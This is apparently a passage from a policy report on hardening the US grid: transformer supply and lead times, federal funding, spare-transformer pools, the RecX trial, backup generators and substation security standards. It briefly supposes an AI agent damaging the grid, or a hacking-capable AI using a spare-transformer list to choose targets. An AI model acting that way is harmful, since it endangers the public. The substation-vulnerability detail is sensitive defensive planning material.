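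Construction of the transformer plant began on June 29, 2026, according to Hitachi Energy (2026), about six months later than planned. WSLS's *Hitachi breaks ground on $457 million facility, 825 new jobs created* (2026), a local television report on the ceremony, put the construction time at around three years, which would mean completion in mid-2029. The company may make its first transformers in 2028 if it can start production in one part of the building while crews finish the rest, but 2029 is the safer date for planning.

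Later in 2026, Hitachi Energy announced its other large project, a $528 million factory in Gallman, Mississippi. According to T&D World's *Hitachi Energy Selects Mississippi for $528M Transformer Factory*, construction should begin late that year and production in 2029. The factory will more than double the company's capacity in the state, but it will also replace an older plant a few miles away, so only part of its output will be additional.

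Hitachi Energy's Gallman plant will do little for the biggest substations. Kearney and Kaneko report in *Hitachi Energy va investir 528 millions de dollars dans une nouvelle usine* (Reuters, in French) that it will make medium-power transformers for data centers, chip factories and other heavy users of electricity. The company expects to make dozens of these a year. They are about the size of a detached garage, while the largest grid transformers are the size of a two-story house.

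| Factory | Announced | Planned first production | Latest expectation | Announcement to first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte | February 2024 | Early 2026 | Early 2027 | About 3 years |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston | September 2025 | Second half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 to mid-2029 | About 3 to 4 years |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman | 2026 | 2029 | 2029 | About 2 to 3 years |

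Both companies already had factories or other operations near their new sites, with managers and skilled workers in the area. A newcomer would probably take longer. It would also have to persuade utilities to trust its transformers, and many utilities would want to see several years of service first.

### Is there really a shortage?

In January 2026, POWER magazine reported a disagreement over whether the industry is short of capacity. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30 percent short of demand for power transformers and 10 percent short for distribution transformers. Patrick Tarver disagreed, telling the magazine, "There is not a shortage." He owns Bolt Electrical, a small brokerage that arranges sales for transformer manufacturers in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to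 14 months, and that others could too.

Tarver blames utilities' purchasing practices, saying that their approved-vendor lists and layers of qualification rules favor manufacturers they already know, so alternative suppliers never reach anyone with the authority to try them. He also says manufacturers exaggerate material shortages to keep prices up. He has a financial interest in this argument, since he earns a margin of 12 to 15 percent on the transformers he sells.

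Tarver's delivery times are also closer to the surveys' than they look, because he counts from approval of the engineering drawings and Wood Mackenzie counts from receipt of the order. If the drawings took six months to produce and approve, his customer would wait 18 to 20 months from the order, compared with a survey average of about 29. That is still a large gap, but a broker finding openings for a few customers does not show that the same factories could serve the whole market.

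BloombergNEF's separate figures support the analysts. BloombergNEF found that lead times for transformers of 100 MVA and above had more than doubled since 2019, and that American prices had risen by 79 percent. Members of the industry mostly agree. Transformer Magazine (2026) reports that supply chain and lead time problems dominated the answers to an industry survey, and its columnist considers them structural. But buyers would also face rising prices and long waits if they all ordered from a few familiar companies while others had room for more orders, which is roughly Tarver's claim.

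Energy Central's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* summarizes a May 2026 Reuters report that power developers were paying heavy premiums to reserve factory slots years ahead, before they had projects for the transformers. Some of the apparent demand may therefore come from projects that will never go ahead. But developers would be unlikely to pay a premium for a distant slot if they knew they could get a suitable transformer in little over a year.

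Standardization also gives Tarver's side some support. Kaufmann Electric, a German substation builder, told pv magazine that it uses one transformer design for about 80 percent of its projects. This is easier for a company that repeatedly builds similar substations than for an American utility whose substations were built over several decades and have different voltages, layouts and impedances.

POWER concluded that Tarver's claim is hard to check because large transformers are custom-made and utilities have legitimate reasons for strict rules on testing, cybersecurity and domestic content. Delivery records would help most. If brokers and manufacturers shared them, an outside auditor could compare the dates of order, drawing approval and delivery for transformers of the same size and voltage. The auditor would also need factory test results and several years of failure records, since a fast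 delivery is of little use if the transformer fails in its third year.

Factories' production schedules would be just as useful. If plants outside the usual vendor lists had empty slots and could make 345 kV units that pass American tests, buying practices would be a large part of the problem. If those plants were also full, the analysts would be right. A group of utilities could find out by asking for bids on the same transformer from its approved vendors and from any other manufacturers able to make it, then buying a few from each.

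The answer affects which hardening work should come first. Approving another manufacturer requires factory visits, paperwork and perhaps a trial order, and costs far less than building a plant. Whoever turns out to be right, a utility that did this now would have another place to order from after an attack. Approval would be much harder in the weeks after the attack, when engineers would be busy restoring power and every supplier would be receiving calls. But even if Tarver is right, his 12 to 14 months is too long for an emergency that gives less than a year's warning.

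### Paying for new capacity

The US government can also intervene directly under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Under section 303, in Title III, the government can buy goods, promise to buy them later or help pay for new production capacity. A promise to buy addresses manufacturers' fear of a slump, because they keep at least one customer if the others disappear.

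President Trump invoked section 303 for grid equipment on April 20, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, core steel and manufacturing tools, among other items, so the government could use it to address nearly every bottleneck in building a new factory. Trump found that American industry could not reasonably be expected to supply them in time on its own. He also waived the Act's usual conditions, which include notifying Congress beforehand. The order did not specify an amount of money.

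When Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for grid equipment, the Department of Energy had named no projects, funding or timetable, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. The department has since drawn on $1 billion that Congress appropriated for energy projects it considers critical to national security. That would pay for two factories like the one in South Boston, with some left over, if the government covered the full cost.

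The grid projects the Department of Energy announced in autumn 2026 were for power lines. The department promised up to $150 million toward a new 223-mile line in Alaska's Railbelt, which would give the region a second route for power between its main population centers and military bases (*Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project*, 2026). It promised up to another $50 million for better wires and line monitoring in Virginia and West Virginia, a project that would take 48 months (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). In *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, Boudreau (2026) linked the use of defense money to an older infrastructure grant that was running out.

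The two awards total at most $200 million, a fifth of the appropriation, and the department announced only that it intends to provide the money. Both would strengthen the grid, and the Alaska line would help it keep working if the existing route were lost, but neither would produce transformers.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026), issued on October 30, offers up to $187 million for American-made materials and parts and up to $50 million for refurbishing old equipment. It does not mention the Defense Production Act. T&D World's *DOE Launches $237M Grid SCALED Initiative to Boost Domestic Supply Chains* (2026) describes this funding as the first major round of a program that can spend up to $375 million.

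The materials grants will take years to have an effect. Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the calendar. The department expects to make awards on September 23, 2027, almost eleven months after inviting applications. Winners then have up to 12 months to prepare and, if they pass a review, up to 36 months to expand production. A steel or bushing maker that used all of this time would finish in September 2031:

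11 + 12 + 36 = 59 months

The grants for materials and parts range from $1 million to $25 million, and recipients must pay at least half of their project costs. The grants could help a bushing maker add a production line, but the largest is about a twentieth of what Hitachi Energy is spending in South Boston. The refurbishment projects should finish sooner, within 24 months of the award. Their grants pay utilities and repair shops to return retired transformers and breakers to stock, so utilities don't have to wait for a new unit when an old one is worth repairing.

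President Biden signed a similar Title III determination for transformers and other grid components in June 2022, along with others for solar parts, insulation, heat pumps and equipment for making hydrogen. Heat pump manufacturers then got a $250 million program with application deadlines, which ENR contrasts with the bare announcement of 2026. Transformer makers got no comparable program under the Act, so the 2022 determination shows little about whether Title III can speed up transformer production. The 2026 determination has more money behind it, but companies that might build transformer factories still don't know whether they will get any.

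### Moving an order up the queue

Title I of the Defense Production Act can get a transformer delivered sooner by letting the government give its contract a priority rating. A company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it and fill it before its unrated ones. The company can pass the rating on to its suppliers, so the steel and bushings for that transformer move up their queues as well. The government can use these powers to prepare for an emergency as well as respond to one, so in principle it could give orders for spare transformers priority now.

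Priority ratings create no extra capacity. If the government rated 24 transformers at Charlotte during its first year of production, those orders would take all the output planned for that year, and everyone else in the queue would wait a year longer. Some of those customers would be power plants waiting for step-up transformers, or utilities replacing units close to failing. Ratings are a sensible way to get a few transformers to the places that need them most, but using them for dozens at once could cause new shortages elsewhere on the grid.

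Ratings also have no legal force over factories abroad, which supply most of the country's large transformers. To get transformers from those factories, Washington would have to ask other governments or outbid their utilities. An American factory can fill a rated order only if it has the equipment to build the unit, and the existing South Boston plant makes smaller transformers than the new one will. Until the new plant opens in 2028 or 2029, fewer domestic factories will be able to fill an emergency order for the largest units.

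## Spare transformers, shared pools and backup power

A utility that already owns a suitable spare transformer avoids the factory queue and the time needed to design, wind and test a new unit. Its crews only have to move the spare, connect it and energize it. *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, a summary by the US Department of Homeland Security, says this takes two months or more by conventional methods, compared with about three years for a new unit. This saves time only if the spare fits the site and survived whatever destroyed the original.

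### Finding one that fits

Most of the 10 utilities that auditors interviewed for GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) kept spares. Some were "cold" spares in storage. Others were "hot" spares, which are already connected and running but exceed what the substation needs, so they can take over from a failed transformer without being moved. Some utilities could also take a transformer from a less important substation, which requires no upfront spending.

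Sources disagree on how many sites one spare transformer can serve. Utilities and manufacturers told GAO that substations and large transformers are so unstandardized that a spare can rarely replace more than one specific unit. *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs*, from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), describes equipment within a voltage class, such as 345 to 138 kV, as "generally interchangeable". EEI, the trade association of shareholder-owned utilities, helps run two of the sharing programs and has reason to be optimistic. Both accounts can be true, because engineers might accept a poorer match in an emergency. They could not use a transformer with the wrong voltage, but they might use one with the right voltages and the wrong impedance if it could run alone, or at part of its rating, until a proper replacement arrived.

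A utility can make its spares more useful by buying transformers in fewer designs, but this is slow. One utility told GAO that it needed about 15 years to settle on common specifications and sign a long-term purchase contract, because its engineers found it hard to agree.

A transformer with adjustable settings would avoid some of these disagreements. DOE's *R&D Efforts to Address Transformer Supply* describes a prototype that the department and General Electric built and put into service. It can carry up to 100 MVA, its low-voltage side can be set to 57.5, 69 or 80.5 kV, and its impedance is adjustable, so one spare could stand in for any of several different units. Pereira lists nine newer projects on flexible and other advanced transformers, which share a little over $20 million in federal money, enough to buy about two large transformers at the highest price utilities gave GAO.

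### Storage, transport and cost

The quickest spare to install is one already at the substation, but it is also the most exposed, because a gunman who can see the working transformer can probably see the spare. *Increasing On-Shore On-Hand Supply of Transmission Equipment* (2018), from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, warns that spares are likely to be lost in the same event unless utilities keep them at secure sites elsewhere. The association represents companies that sell transformers, but the argument doesn't depend on its endorsement. A utility that keeps the spare on site needs to protect it with the same walls and cameras as the original.

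A spare transformer stored away from the substation has to be moved there after an attack. One utility told GAO that trucking a large transformer about 275 miles cost more than $400,000. The heaviest loads travel on special rail cars called Schnabel cars, and in April 2023 the country had ten dedicated to the electrical industry. A utility that GAO visited owned two custom rail cars for its transformers, and both were out of service for repairs.

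Utilities told GAO that a transformer could cost as much as $10 million to buy. Some could not afford a spare, even though they ran transformers critical to the wider grid. Others doubted that regulators would let them recover the money from customers, and some larger utilities had won approval for only part of what they bought. Prices for large transformers also rose roughly 40 percent after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to federal data cited by the Congressional Research Service.

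NIAC suggested that FERC support including more critical spares in the rate base, the assets on which a regulated utility earns a return. This might do more than a grant, since the return would give utilities a reason to buy spares. It would also raise customers' bills while the spares sat in storage.

### The RecX trial

In 2012 a group led by DHS tested how fast it could move a spare transformer designed for rapid transport. T&D World's *Ready to Roll* lists the other members as the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research body; ABB, a transformer manufacturer; and CenterPoint Energy, the Houston utility that provided the substation. The group called the prototype the Recovery Transformer, or RecX.

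RecX's designers split one very large transformer into three. Grids carry power on three sets of wires, called phases, and a transformer can serve all three or only one. RecX used a 200 MVA unit for each phase, or 600 MVA in all, roughly the average demand of 480,000 homes. The units were autotransformers, which save steel and copper by sharing part of a winding between the two voltages. Heat-resistant insulation reduced their size further.

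Other features saved time at the substation. T&D World's *Recovery Transformer Program Produces EHV Replacement Prototype* explains that crews could quickly remove and refit the bushings, cooling system and oil-expansion tanks. Crews could also unload the units without a crane and set them on a portable pad instead of pouring concrete and waiting for it to cure.

The designers chose 345 to 138 kV because a study had found it the most common ratio in the country. Stiegemeier, who led the design at ABB, gives a day-by-day account of the trial in *RecX*.

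| Day in March 2012 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Monday 12 | Crews take the units from storage in St. Louis and load them onto trailers |
| Tuesday 13 | All the trailers reach the Houston substation by evening |
| Wednesday 14 | Assembly begins |
| Friday 16 | Assembly and testing are nearly complete |
| Saturday 17 | Crews finish in the morning and energize the units by evening |

The whole exercise took 5 days, 10 hours and 10 minutes. The units then passed a year of monitoring and were still running in late 2015. Stiegemeier puts the journey at more than 900 miles, while Electronic Design's *DHS Successfully Tests Rapid Recovery Transformers* gives 800.

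The estimate of how much time RecX saved depends on the conventional time used for comparison. Electronic Design reports a cut of about 75 percent, which implies a conventional time of around three weeks. The cut would be about 90 percent using the two months DHS gives. Two months is probably more accurate for a transformer that has to go by rail, since the railroad must plan the route.

The crews in the trial knew the date, route and destination in advance, and they had one set of units to install at an undamaged site. After an attack, crews might first have to clear wreckage and drain spilled oil, and they might also have to replace breakers. Even if this extra work tripled the time, a spare of this kind would be working within about three weeks.

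RecX shortened only transport and installation. Stiegemeier cautions that such a unit still takes months to build, so a utility without one in storage would wait about as long as before. The trial therefore supports buying transformers of this type in advance. It also suggests starting with 345 to 138 kV sites, since one set of that ratio could serve more substations than a set of any other.

### Four ways to share

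NEMA argues that no utility can afford to stock enough spare transformers for its own worst case, so utilities pool their spares. American utilities have four main sharing programs.

| Program | Members | What releases the equipment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | 57 owners, March 2023 | An act of terrorism and a presidential declaration of emergency | Transformers between transmission voltages, in eight classes |
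| SpareConnect | 120 owners, March 2023 | Any emergency or unusual failure, if the owner of the spare agrees | Transmission and step-up transformers, and parts such as bushings and fans |
| RESTORE | 18 companies with 40 utilities, October 2022 | A catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or affects the grid's stability | Transformers in seven classes, and other equipment |
| Grid Assurance | 31 companies in parts of 28 states, March 2023 | The subscriber's own declaration of an attack, solar storm, earthquake or similar event | Transformers and circuit breakers, in seven classes as of 2021 |

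The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) and several utilities formed the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) in 2006 to prepare for terrorism. In an order that year, FERC described the program's purpose as increasing the industry's inventory of spare transformers. Each member signs a binding contract to keep a set number of spares, buying more if necessary, and to sell them to any member that suffers an attack. According to a filing by American Electric Power, a member, to Kentucky's regulators (AEP 2007), the seller may choose to charge either the cost of a replacement or the transformer's remaining book value, and the buyer also pays for loading, shipping and tax. Members get their regulators' approval when they join, so they don't have to seek it during an emergency.

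According to EEI's *Emergency Response Programs Playbooks*, STEP is triggered only if an act of terrorism destroys or disables at least one substation and the president then declares an emergency. A solar storm or a hurricane would not qualify, and damage that an AI agent caused without anyone intending it might not either. Members could lose days arguing over whether such damage counted as terrorism. They could avoid this by amending the contract now, which would require lawyers and perhaps regulators but no new equipment. STEP also excludes generator step-up transformers, so a power plant that lost one would have to look elsewhere.

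SpareConnect, which EEI also supports, does cover step-up transformers, but it is only a contact list. Members can quickly find out whom to call at another company that uses the same voltages, and the two then negotiate, with no obligation to sell. The program deliberately keeps no central database of spares, which slows searches but prevents a hacker from finding the locations of the country's spare transformers in a single file.

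RESTORE, a program of the North American Transmission Forum, an association of transmission owners, resembles STEP but has a broader trigger. Each member buys and stores its own equipment and must sell what it has committed when a qualifying event occurs. A member can use a committed transformer for its own needs or also commit it to other sharing programs, so adding up the programs' totals would count some spares twice.

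Grid Assurance, which power companies founded in 2016, works more like insurance. Subscribers pay a fee, and the company buys spares, stores them in secure warehouses and plans the routes to subscribers' substations in advance. These spares are in addition to those that utilities own. Subscribers can draw on them after a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse as well as a shooting, and they declare the event themselves. Grid Assurance is the best suited of the four to an AI emergency, in which the cause of the damage might be unclear for weeks.

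EEI says that energy companies individually own hundreds of additional spare transformers, but neither EEI nor GAO gives the number of units in any of the pools. There are good security reasons for keeping these figures private, but without them an outsider can't tell whether the pools would cover ten simultaneous losses, let alone fifty.

### Twelve lost, four spares

Pools save money because members seldom need the same spare at the same time. Imagine ten utilities, each with six transformers of one type. Every transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and a new one takes three years to arrive. Across all ten utilities, the expected number of failures while waiting for a replacement is:

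60 transformers × 0.01 per year × 3 years = 1.8

If ten utilities each keep one spare, the chance that at least one of them has two or more failures in three years, and so runs short, is about 13 percent. If they share four spares instead, the chance of more than four failures among them in three years is about 4 percent. Sharing gives them better protection with six fewer transformers, which saves $60 million at $10 million each.

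The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and an attack breaks that assumption. Suppose saboteurs destroy twelve of the sixty in one night. The pool puts four replacements in service within about two months. The other eight sites have to order. If the first new unit arrives after 36 months and the factory can deliver one every two months after that, the last arrives in month 50:

36 + 7 × 2 = 50

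The pool is also empty for those four years. At the normal failure rate, the 48 surviving transformers would have about two more breakdowns in that time, with no spare for either. Ten utilities that had never pooled their spares would have had up to ten to send, so a pool sized for ordinary failures can leave its members worse off in a coordinated attack. A program can prevent this by making members hold more spares than ordinary failures require, as STEP's commitments may do, or by buying additional spares, as Grid Assurance does.

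The damage would not necessarily cause twelve blackouts lasting years, because operators would reroute power and put the four spares where they restored the most service. They might also rotate outages in areas that were still short of electricity. Ten utilities could choose the four sites more easily if they had agreed on the criteria beforehand.

Eight more spares would close the gap. At $10 million each, they would cost $80 million, plus the cost of storing and guarding them. The purchase price would come to $20 per customer if the ten utilities served four million customers, which a regulator might find reasonable. But the utilities would need to order the spares about four years before the attack, and nobody can know whether the right number is eight or thirty.

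### Should the government own a reserve?

Congress asked DOE for a reserve plan in 2015. DOE replied in March 2017 that the best strategy was to rely on voluntary industry programs and NERC's existing standards, and promised to help small utilities take part. When GAO followed up in 2023, DOE officials could not identify anything the department had done for those utilities. None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities GAO spoke to belonged to a sharing program. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had not heard of the programs. Yet small utilities may own substations whose loss would cause large outages.

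A 2021 law required DOE to assess a national inventory of spare transformers by May 2022. DOE had still not finished in July 2023. In its July 2024 report to Congress on large transformers, DOE again preferred industry programs. As of May 2026, it still had not written the plan GAO wanted for widening participation.

The utilities and industry groups that GAO interviewed mostly opposed a federal stock of spare transformers. A government order for dozens of transformers would join the same queue as everyone else's and could lengthen waits and raise prices. The government would need many different types to serve the whole country, several guarded storage sites, and a rule for allocating transformers in a shortage. Some utilities also thought a federal stock would duplicate their own programs. GAO cautions that its interviews don't represent the whole industry.

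The objection about the queue applies to any buyer. Eight extra spares for an industry pool take up the same factory time as eight for the government and delay other customers just as much. The added safety may well be worth that delay for a small number of common transformer types. The objection is much stronger against a large, rushed federal purchase, such as one ordered after the first signs of a crisis.

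NIAC's virtual reserve would avoid the queue by buying transformers when factories have spare capacity. The government would set a threshold for domestic manufacturers' capacity use. If orders took use below that threshold, it would buy transformers of the most common sizes and types and store them near ports, waterways and railroads. It would sell them when the market tightened and lead times became unacceptable. NIAC compares this to the way the Department of Agriculture supports crop prices.

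A NEMA official, Peter Ferrell, told Utility Dive that the proposal was "an economic tool" to give manufacturers the confidence to expand, not a physical reserve. NEMA had a seat on the subcommittee that wrote the report, and its members would gain from a guaranteed customer.

NIAC's proposed reserve would do little for an emergency in the next few years. It would start empty and fill only in a market slump, and Wood Mackenzie expects large transformers to remain in short supply until at least 2030. The government would also sell down the stock whenever the market was tight, which may be when an attack would do most harm. It could fix this by keeping a minimum stock that it never sold for commercial reasons, which would fit NIAC's aim of rapid withdrawal in emergencies.

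Little has come of the proposal so far. Manufacturers sought about $1.2 billion in 2024 to expand production, but the Senate spending bill that included money for the expansion stalled that summer. The Defense Production Act order of April 2026 allows the government to promise purchases, but none of the grid funding DOE announced that year created a stock of new transformers, though the refurbishment grants come closest.

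Utilities suggested cheaper ways to help. Federal power agencies could store privately owned spares on their own guarded land, which uses no factory capacity and could begin within months. The government could also compile a national list of available spares. The list would make spares faster to find, but it would be the kind of central file that SpareConnect avoids, and an AI system skilled at hacking could use it to choose targets. Smaller utilities proposed a federal reserve of mobile substations as a temporary measure.

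### Power without the transformer

Crews can drive mobile substations to a site and connect them in a day or two if the connections match. Road weight limits keep these units small. A 50 MVA mobile unit standing in for a 300 MVA transformer could supply a sixth of the load, which might be enough for the area's hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges if the utility could disconnect everyone else. Utilities would need to decide beforehand which circuits to keep supplied.

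A microgrid is a local network with its own generation that can separate from the main grid and run alone. A military base or a hospital campus might combine solar panels, batteries and a gas or diesel generator. A microgrid needs controls that let it separate safely. Ordinary rooftop solar systems lack these controls and shut down in a blackout to protect repair crews, even in full sun. Panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, which matters in an outage lasting months, but a cloudy week can exhaust the batteries.

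Most critical sites rely on diesel generators, and their limit is fuel. A generator supplying one megawatt burns about 70 gallons an hour:

- Four days: 96 hours × 70 = 6,720 gallons
- Sixty days: 1,440 hours × 70 = 100,800 gallons

Few sites can store 100,000 gallons of diesel. A site that stores four days' supply and runs for two months needs a delivery at least every four days. A thousand such sites in one region would burn about 1.7 million gallons a day, enough to fill nearly 190 tanker trucks of 9,000 gallons each. Fuel depots need electricity to pump fuel, and data centers, which have some of the largest collections of diesel generators, would compete for the same trucks. Natural gas generators don't need truck deliveries, but they depend on pipelines, and some pipeline compressors run on grid power.

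Stores sell small portable generators from stock, though they run out quickly before a hurricane. Large ones are harder to get. Data center developers have bought many of them, and in the mid-2020s sellers commonly quoted lead times of one to two years for diesel units of two megawatts or more. These rough trade figures vary by maker and size, so a hospital planning for 2027 would need a new quote. It would also need a fuel tank and a transfer switch, which disconnects the building from the grid before connecting it to the generator. Other switchgear took 44 weeks in the mid-2025 survey. If the transfer switch took as long, a generator with a lead time of a year or more would still arrive last.

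A site with less time can rent a generator. Rental companies can deliver within days in normal conditions, but after a regional attack they would have far more requests than machines. It takes weeks to arrange a contract that guarantees a particular generator in advance, or a fuel contract that puts a waterworks ahead of ordinary customers. These contracts have the same weakness as a pool of transformers, because a supplier can promise the same generator or fuel truck to several customers, assuming they won't all call at once.

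## Protecting substations from physical attack

Physical protection aims to keep a transformer working through an attack, while a spare shortens the outage afterward. Protection is valuable because a replacement can take four years to arrive. Some protection can also be built without waiting for a manufacturer. A crew can build a barrier beside a transformer from wire baskets and a few truckloads of gravel in less time than a utility takes to write the specification for a new one.

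### What protection consists of

Most substations have no staff on site, so protection has to deter attackers, detect an attack and delay it until someone arrives. Suppose sensors raise the alarm when an intruder reaches the fence, the fence and an inner barrier delay the intruder for 7 minutes, and the police take 20 minutes to arrive. The intruder then has 13 minutes alone with the equipment. Stronger barriers, a closer patrol or sensors that detect the intruder earlier would shorten that time, but sharper cameras would not.

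Fences do little to stop gunfire from outside them. Distance and hiding the equipment help, but neither stops a bullet, so utilities also put walls or steel panels next to the transformer. A wall too close to the radiators could block the airflow that cools them and force the utility to run the transformer below its rating. Crews also need room to reach the equipment with a crane, and metal panels have to stay well away from high-voltage parts.

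Many substations already have firewalls between neighboring transformers, which keep an oil fire in one from destroying the next. These walls also limit the damage from an attack, although they usually leave the other sides of the transformer exposed.

Fast repair also helps protect substations, because an attacker gains less from damage that crews can fix in days. Utilities can prepare by stocking small parts, keeping contractors on call and agreeing in advance with the police on when crews may enter a crime scene.

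The times below are rough estimates for one existing substation in peacetime, counted from the decision to act. They depend heavily on the site.

| Measure | What it does | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and police patrols | Discourage attackers and shorten the response | Days to weeks |
| Repair contracts, parts and drills | Shorten the outage | Weeks to months |
| Temporary barriers of sandbags, concrete blocks or earth-filled baskets | Stop bullets and fragments | Weeks |
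| Cameras, lights and sensors | Detect and record an attack | 3 to 12 months |
| Solid perimeter wall | Hides the equipment and slows intruders | 6 to 18 months |
| Permanent bullet-resistant walls around transformers | Stop bullets | 6 to 24 months |
| Concrete shelter over a transformer | Stops drones | A year or more |
| More distance, by buying land or moving the substation | Keeps attackers farther away | Several years |

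The permanent measures take a long time mainly because of design, purchasing and access. Workers often can't build beside a live transformer, so the utility has to schedule an outage, and some walls need a local permit. Keeping transformers far from the site boundary is cheap at a new substation, where the designer can place them in the middle of a larger plot, but very expensive at an old one surrounded by houses.

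Guards can be put in place faster than any other protection, but they are the hardest to sustain. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time guards. A utility with hundreds of substations could not hire and vet enough guards for all of them during a crisis, so it would have to choose beforehand which sites to guard.

### From Metcalf to the first standard

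On April 16, 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took nearly a month. In slides for NERC, Ratliff put the damage at $15 million. Nobody has been convicted of the attack.

On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write, within 90 days, the first mandatory American standard requiring utilities to protect substations from physical attack. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks* (2014), the commission chose to have owners identify their critical facilities, evaluate the threats to them, and then write and carry out a security plan, rather than require the same protections at every site.

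NERC filed the standard, CIP-014, on May 23, 13 days before the deadline (FERC 2014). FERC approved it that November, and it took effect on October 1, 2015. NERC then made two minor revisions. One removed the word "widespread" from the description of the instability that makes a substation critical, and the other deleted a section on compliance.

NERC's standards normally go through rounds of industry comment and voting, but it produced the first physical security standard in 77 days when the regulator set a deadline. Written that quickly, the standard left much to the owners' judgment, which caused trouble later.

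### Moore County and a slower revision

In November 2022, attacks on six substations in Oregon and Washington disrupted power at five of them. On December 3, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and forced five undamaged ones out of service. Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), an analysis by a security consultancy, counts roughly 42,000 customers without power in cold weather, slightly fewer than the usual figure of 45,000. Duke Energy, the local utility, restored service in about four days.

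These attacks were part of a larger increase in reports. *Substation Physical Security* (Hughes 2023), a presentation for a regional reliability organization, counts more than 160 physical incidents reported to the federal government in 2022 and 41 in the first two months of 2023. These totals include vandalism and suspicious activity, so most of the incidents were far less serious than the Moore County attack. Utilities probably also reported more because a well-publicized attack had made them more alert.

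FERC responded within two weeks, ordering NERC on December 15 to report within 120 days on whether CIP-014 covered the right substations, whether its risk assessment was adequate, and whether every substation on the bulk power system should have a minimum level of protection. In its report, filed on April 14, 2023, NERC did not recommend covering more substations or setting a minimum level of protection for all of them. But it found that owners assessed risk inconsistently, sometimes without enough technical study, which it attributed to vague wording in the standard.

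Rewriting that wording took more than three years. A drafting team formed in November 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. The team put four drafts out for comment and ballot before the final vote in June 2026, with 80 percent of the weighted vote in favor. NERC's board adopted CIP-014-4 that month, and FERC (2026) approved it on September 10.

| Stage | First standard | CIP-014-4 |
|---|---|---|
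| Attack | April 16, 2013 | December 3, 2022 |
| First FERC order | March 7, 2014 | December 15, 2022 |
| NERC asks for approval | May 23, 2014 | July 16, 2026 |
| FERC approves | November 20, 2014 | September 10, 2026 |
| Takes effect | October 1, 2015 | October 1, 2028 |
| Attack to effect | About 30 months | About 70 months |

NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), a draft from June of that year, sets the standard's effective date as the first day of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after FERC's order takes effect. Twenty-four months from September 10, 2026, is September 10, 2028, so the standard would take effect at the start of the next quarter, on October 1, 2028. Ampyx Cyber gives the same date for the plan FERC approved.

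The 24 months are for choosing methods, running simulations and hiring outside reviewers. The old version stays in force until they end, so substations already identified as critical keep their security plans.

The two histories differ partly because FERC's 2014 order set a deadline for a standard, while its 2022 order set one only for a report. A regulator that wanted new security rules during an AI crisis would do better to copy the 2014 order, though even then the standard took effect almost 19 months after the order.

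Emergency powers are faster but narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Directs NERC to Present Security Report in Response to Physical Attacks* (2023) reports that FERC's departing chairman wanted Congress to give the commission authority over grid security in physical emergencies. The energy secretary already has some authority under a 2015 law. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the secretary can order utilities to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. That is long enough to post guards or change how the grid runs, but not to build a wall unless the secretary keeps renewing the order.

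### The steps an owner has to take

Most substations could fail without endangering the wider grid, so the first step in CIP-014 is to identify those that could not. The deadlines below come from NERC's *CIP-014-4 — Physical Security* (2025), the third draft of the standard. According to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, the final version makes no substantive changes to the current standard's steps from verification onward.

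| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| List the substations the standard covers, and any others within 1,500 feet of them | Owner | Every 36 months |
| Assess what the loss of each would do to the grid | Owner | Every 36 months, with the first due by October 1, 2028 |
| Verify the assessment | Unaffiliated planner or analyst | Within 90 days, after which the owner has 60 to respond |
| Evaluate threats and weaknesses | Owner, and the operator of the control center | None of its own, but the plan depends on it |
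| Write a security plan | Owner and operator | Within 120 days of finishing verification |
| Review the evaluation and the plan | Unaffiliated security specialist | Within 90 days, after which the owner has 60 to respond |
| Build and install the measures | Owner and operator | The dates in their own plan |

In the risk assessment, engineers remove a whole substation from a computer model of the grid and simulate the effects. A steady-state simulation shows where the power flows settle afterward and whether they overload other lines. A dynamic simulation follows the first seconds, when generators may fall out of step with each other and disconnect. The draft of the new version requires both. It also requires engineers to test times of high and low demand and to assume that the protective equipment at the site has failed, which makes the disturbance last longer.

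A substation is critical if its loss could cause instability, uncontrolled splitting of the grid, or cascading, in which each failure overloads the next piece of equipment. The draft requires owners to state in advance how much lost generation and demand they consider unacceptable. Otherwise, two owners could run the same simulation and reach opposite conclusions. The control center that operates a critical substation also needs a security plan.

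Outside review guards against an owner that would prefer to list few substations as critical. Hunton's *FERC Releases Final Rule on Physical Security Reliability Standard* quotes the commission's view in 2014 that third-party review adds "an important, independent layer of expertise". The reviewers can only recommend changes, and an owner that disagrees may keep its assessment or plan if it documents the reason.

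If every stage takes the maximum time, the paperwork for a newly identified substation lasts 14 months:

90 + 60 + 120 + 90 + 60 = 420 days

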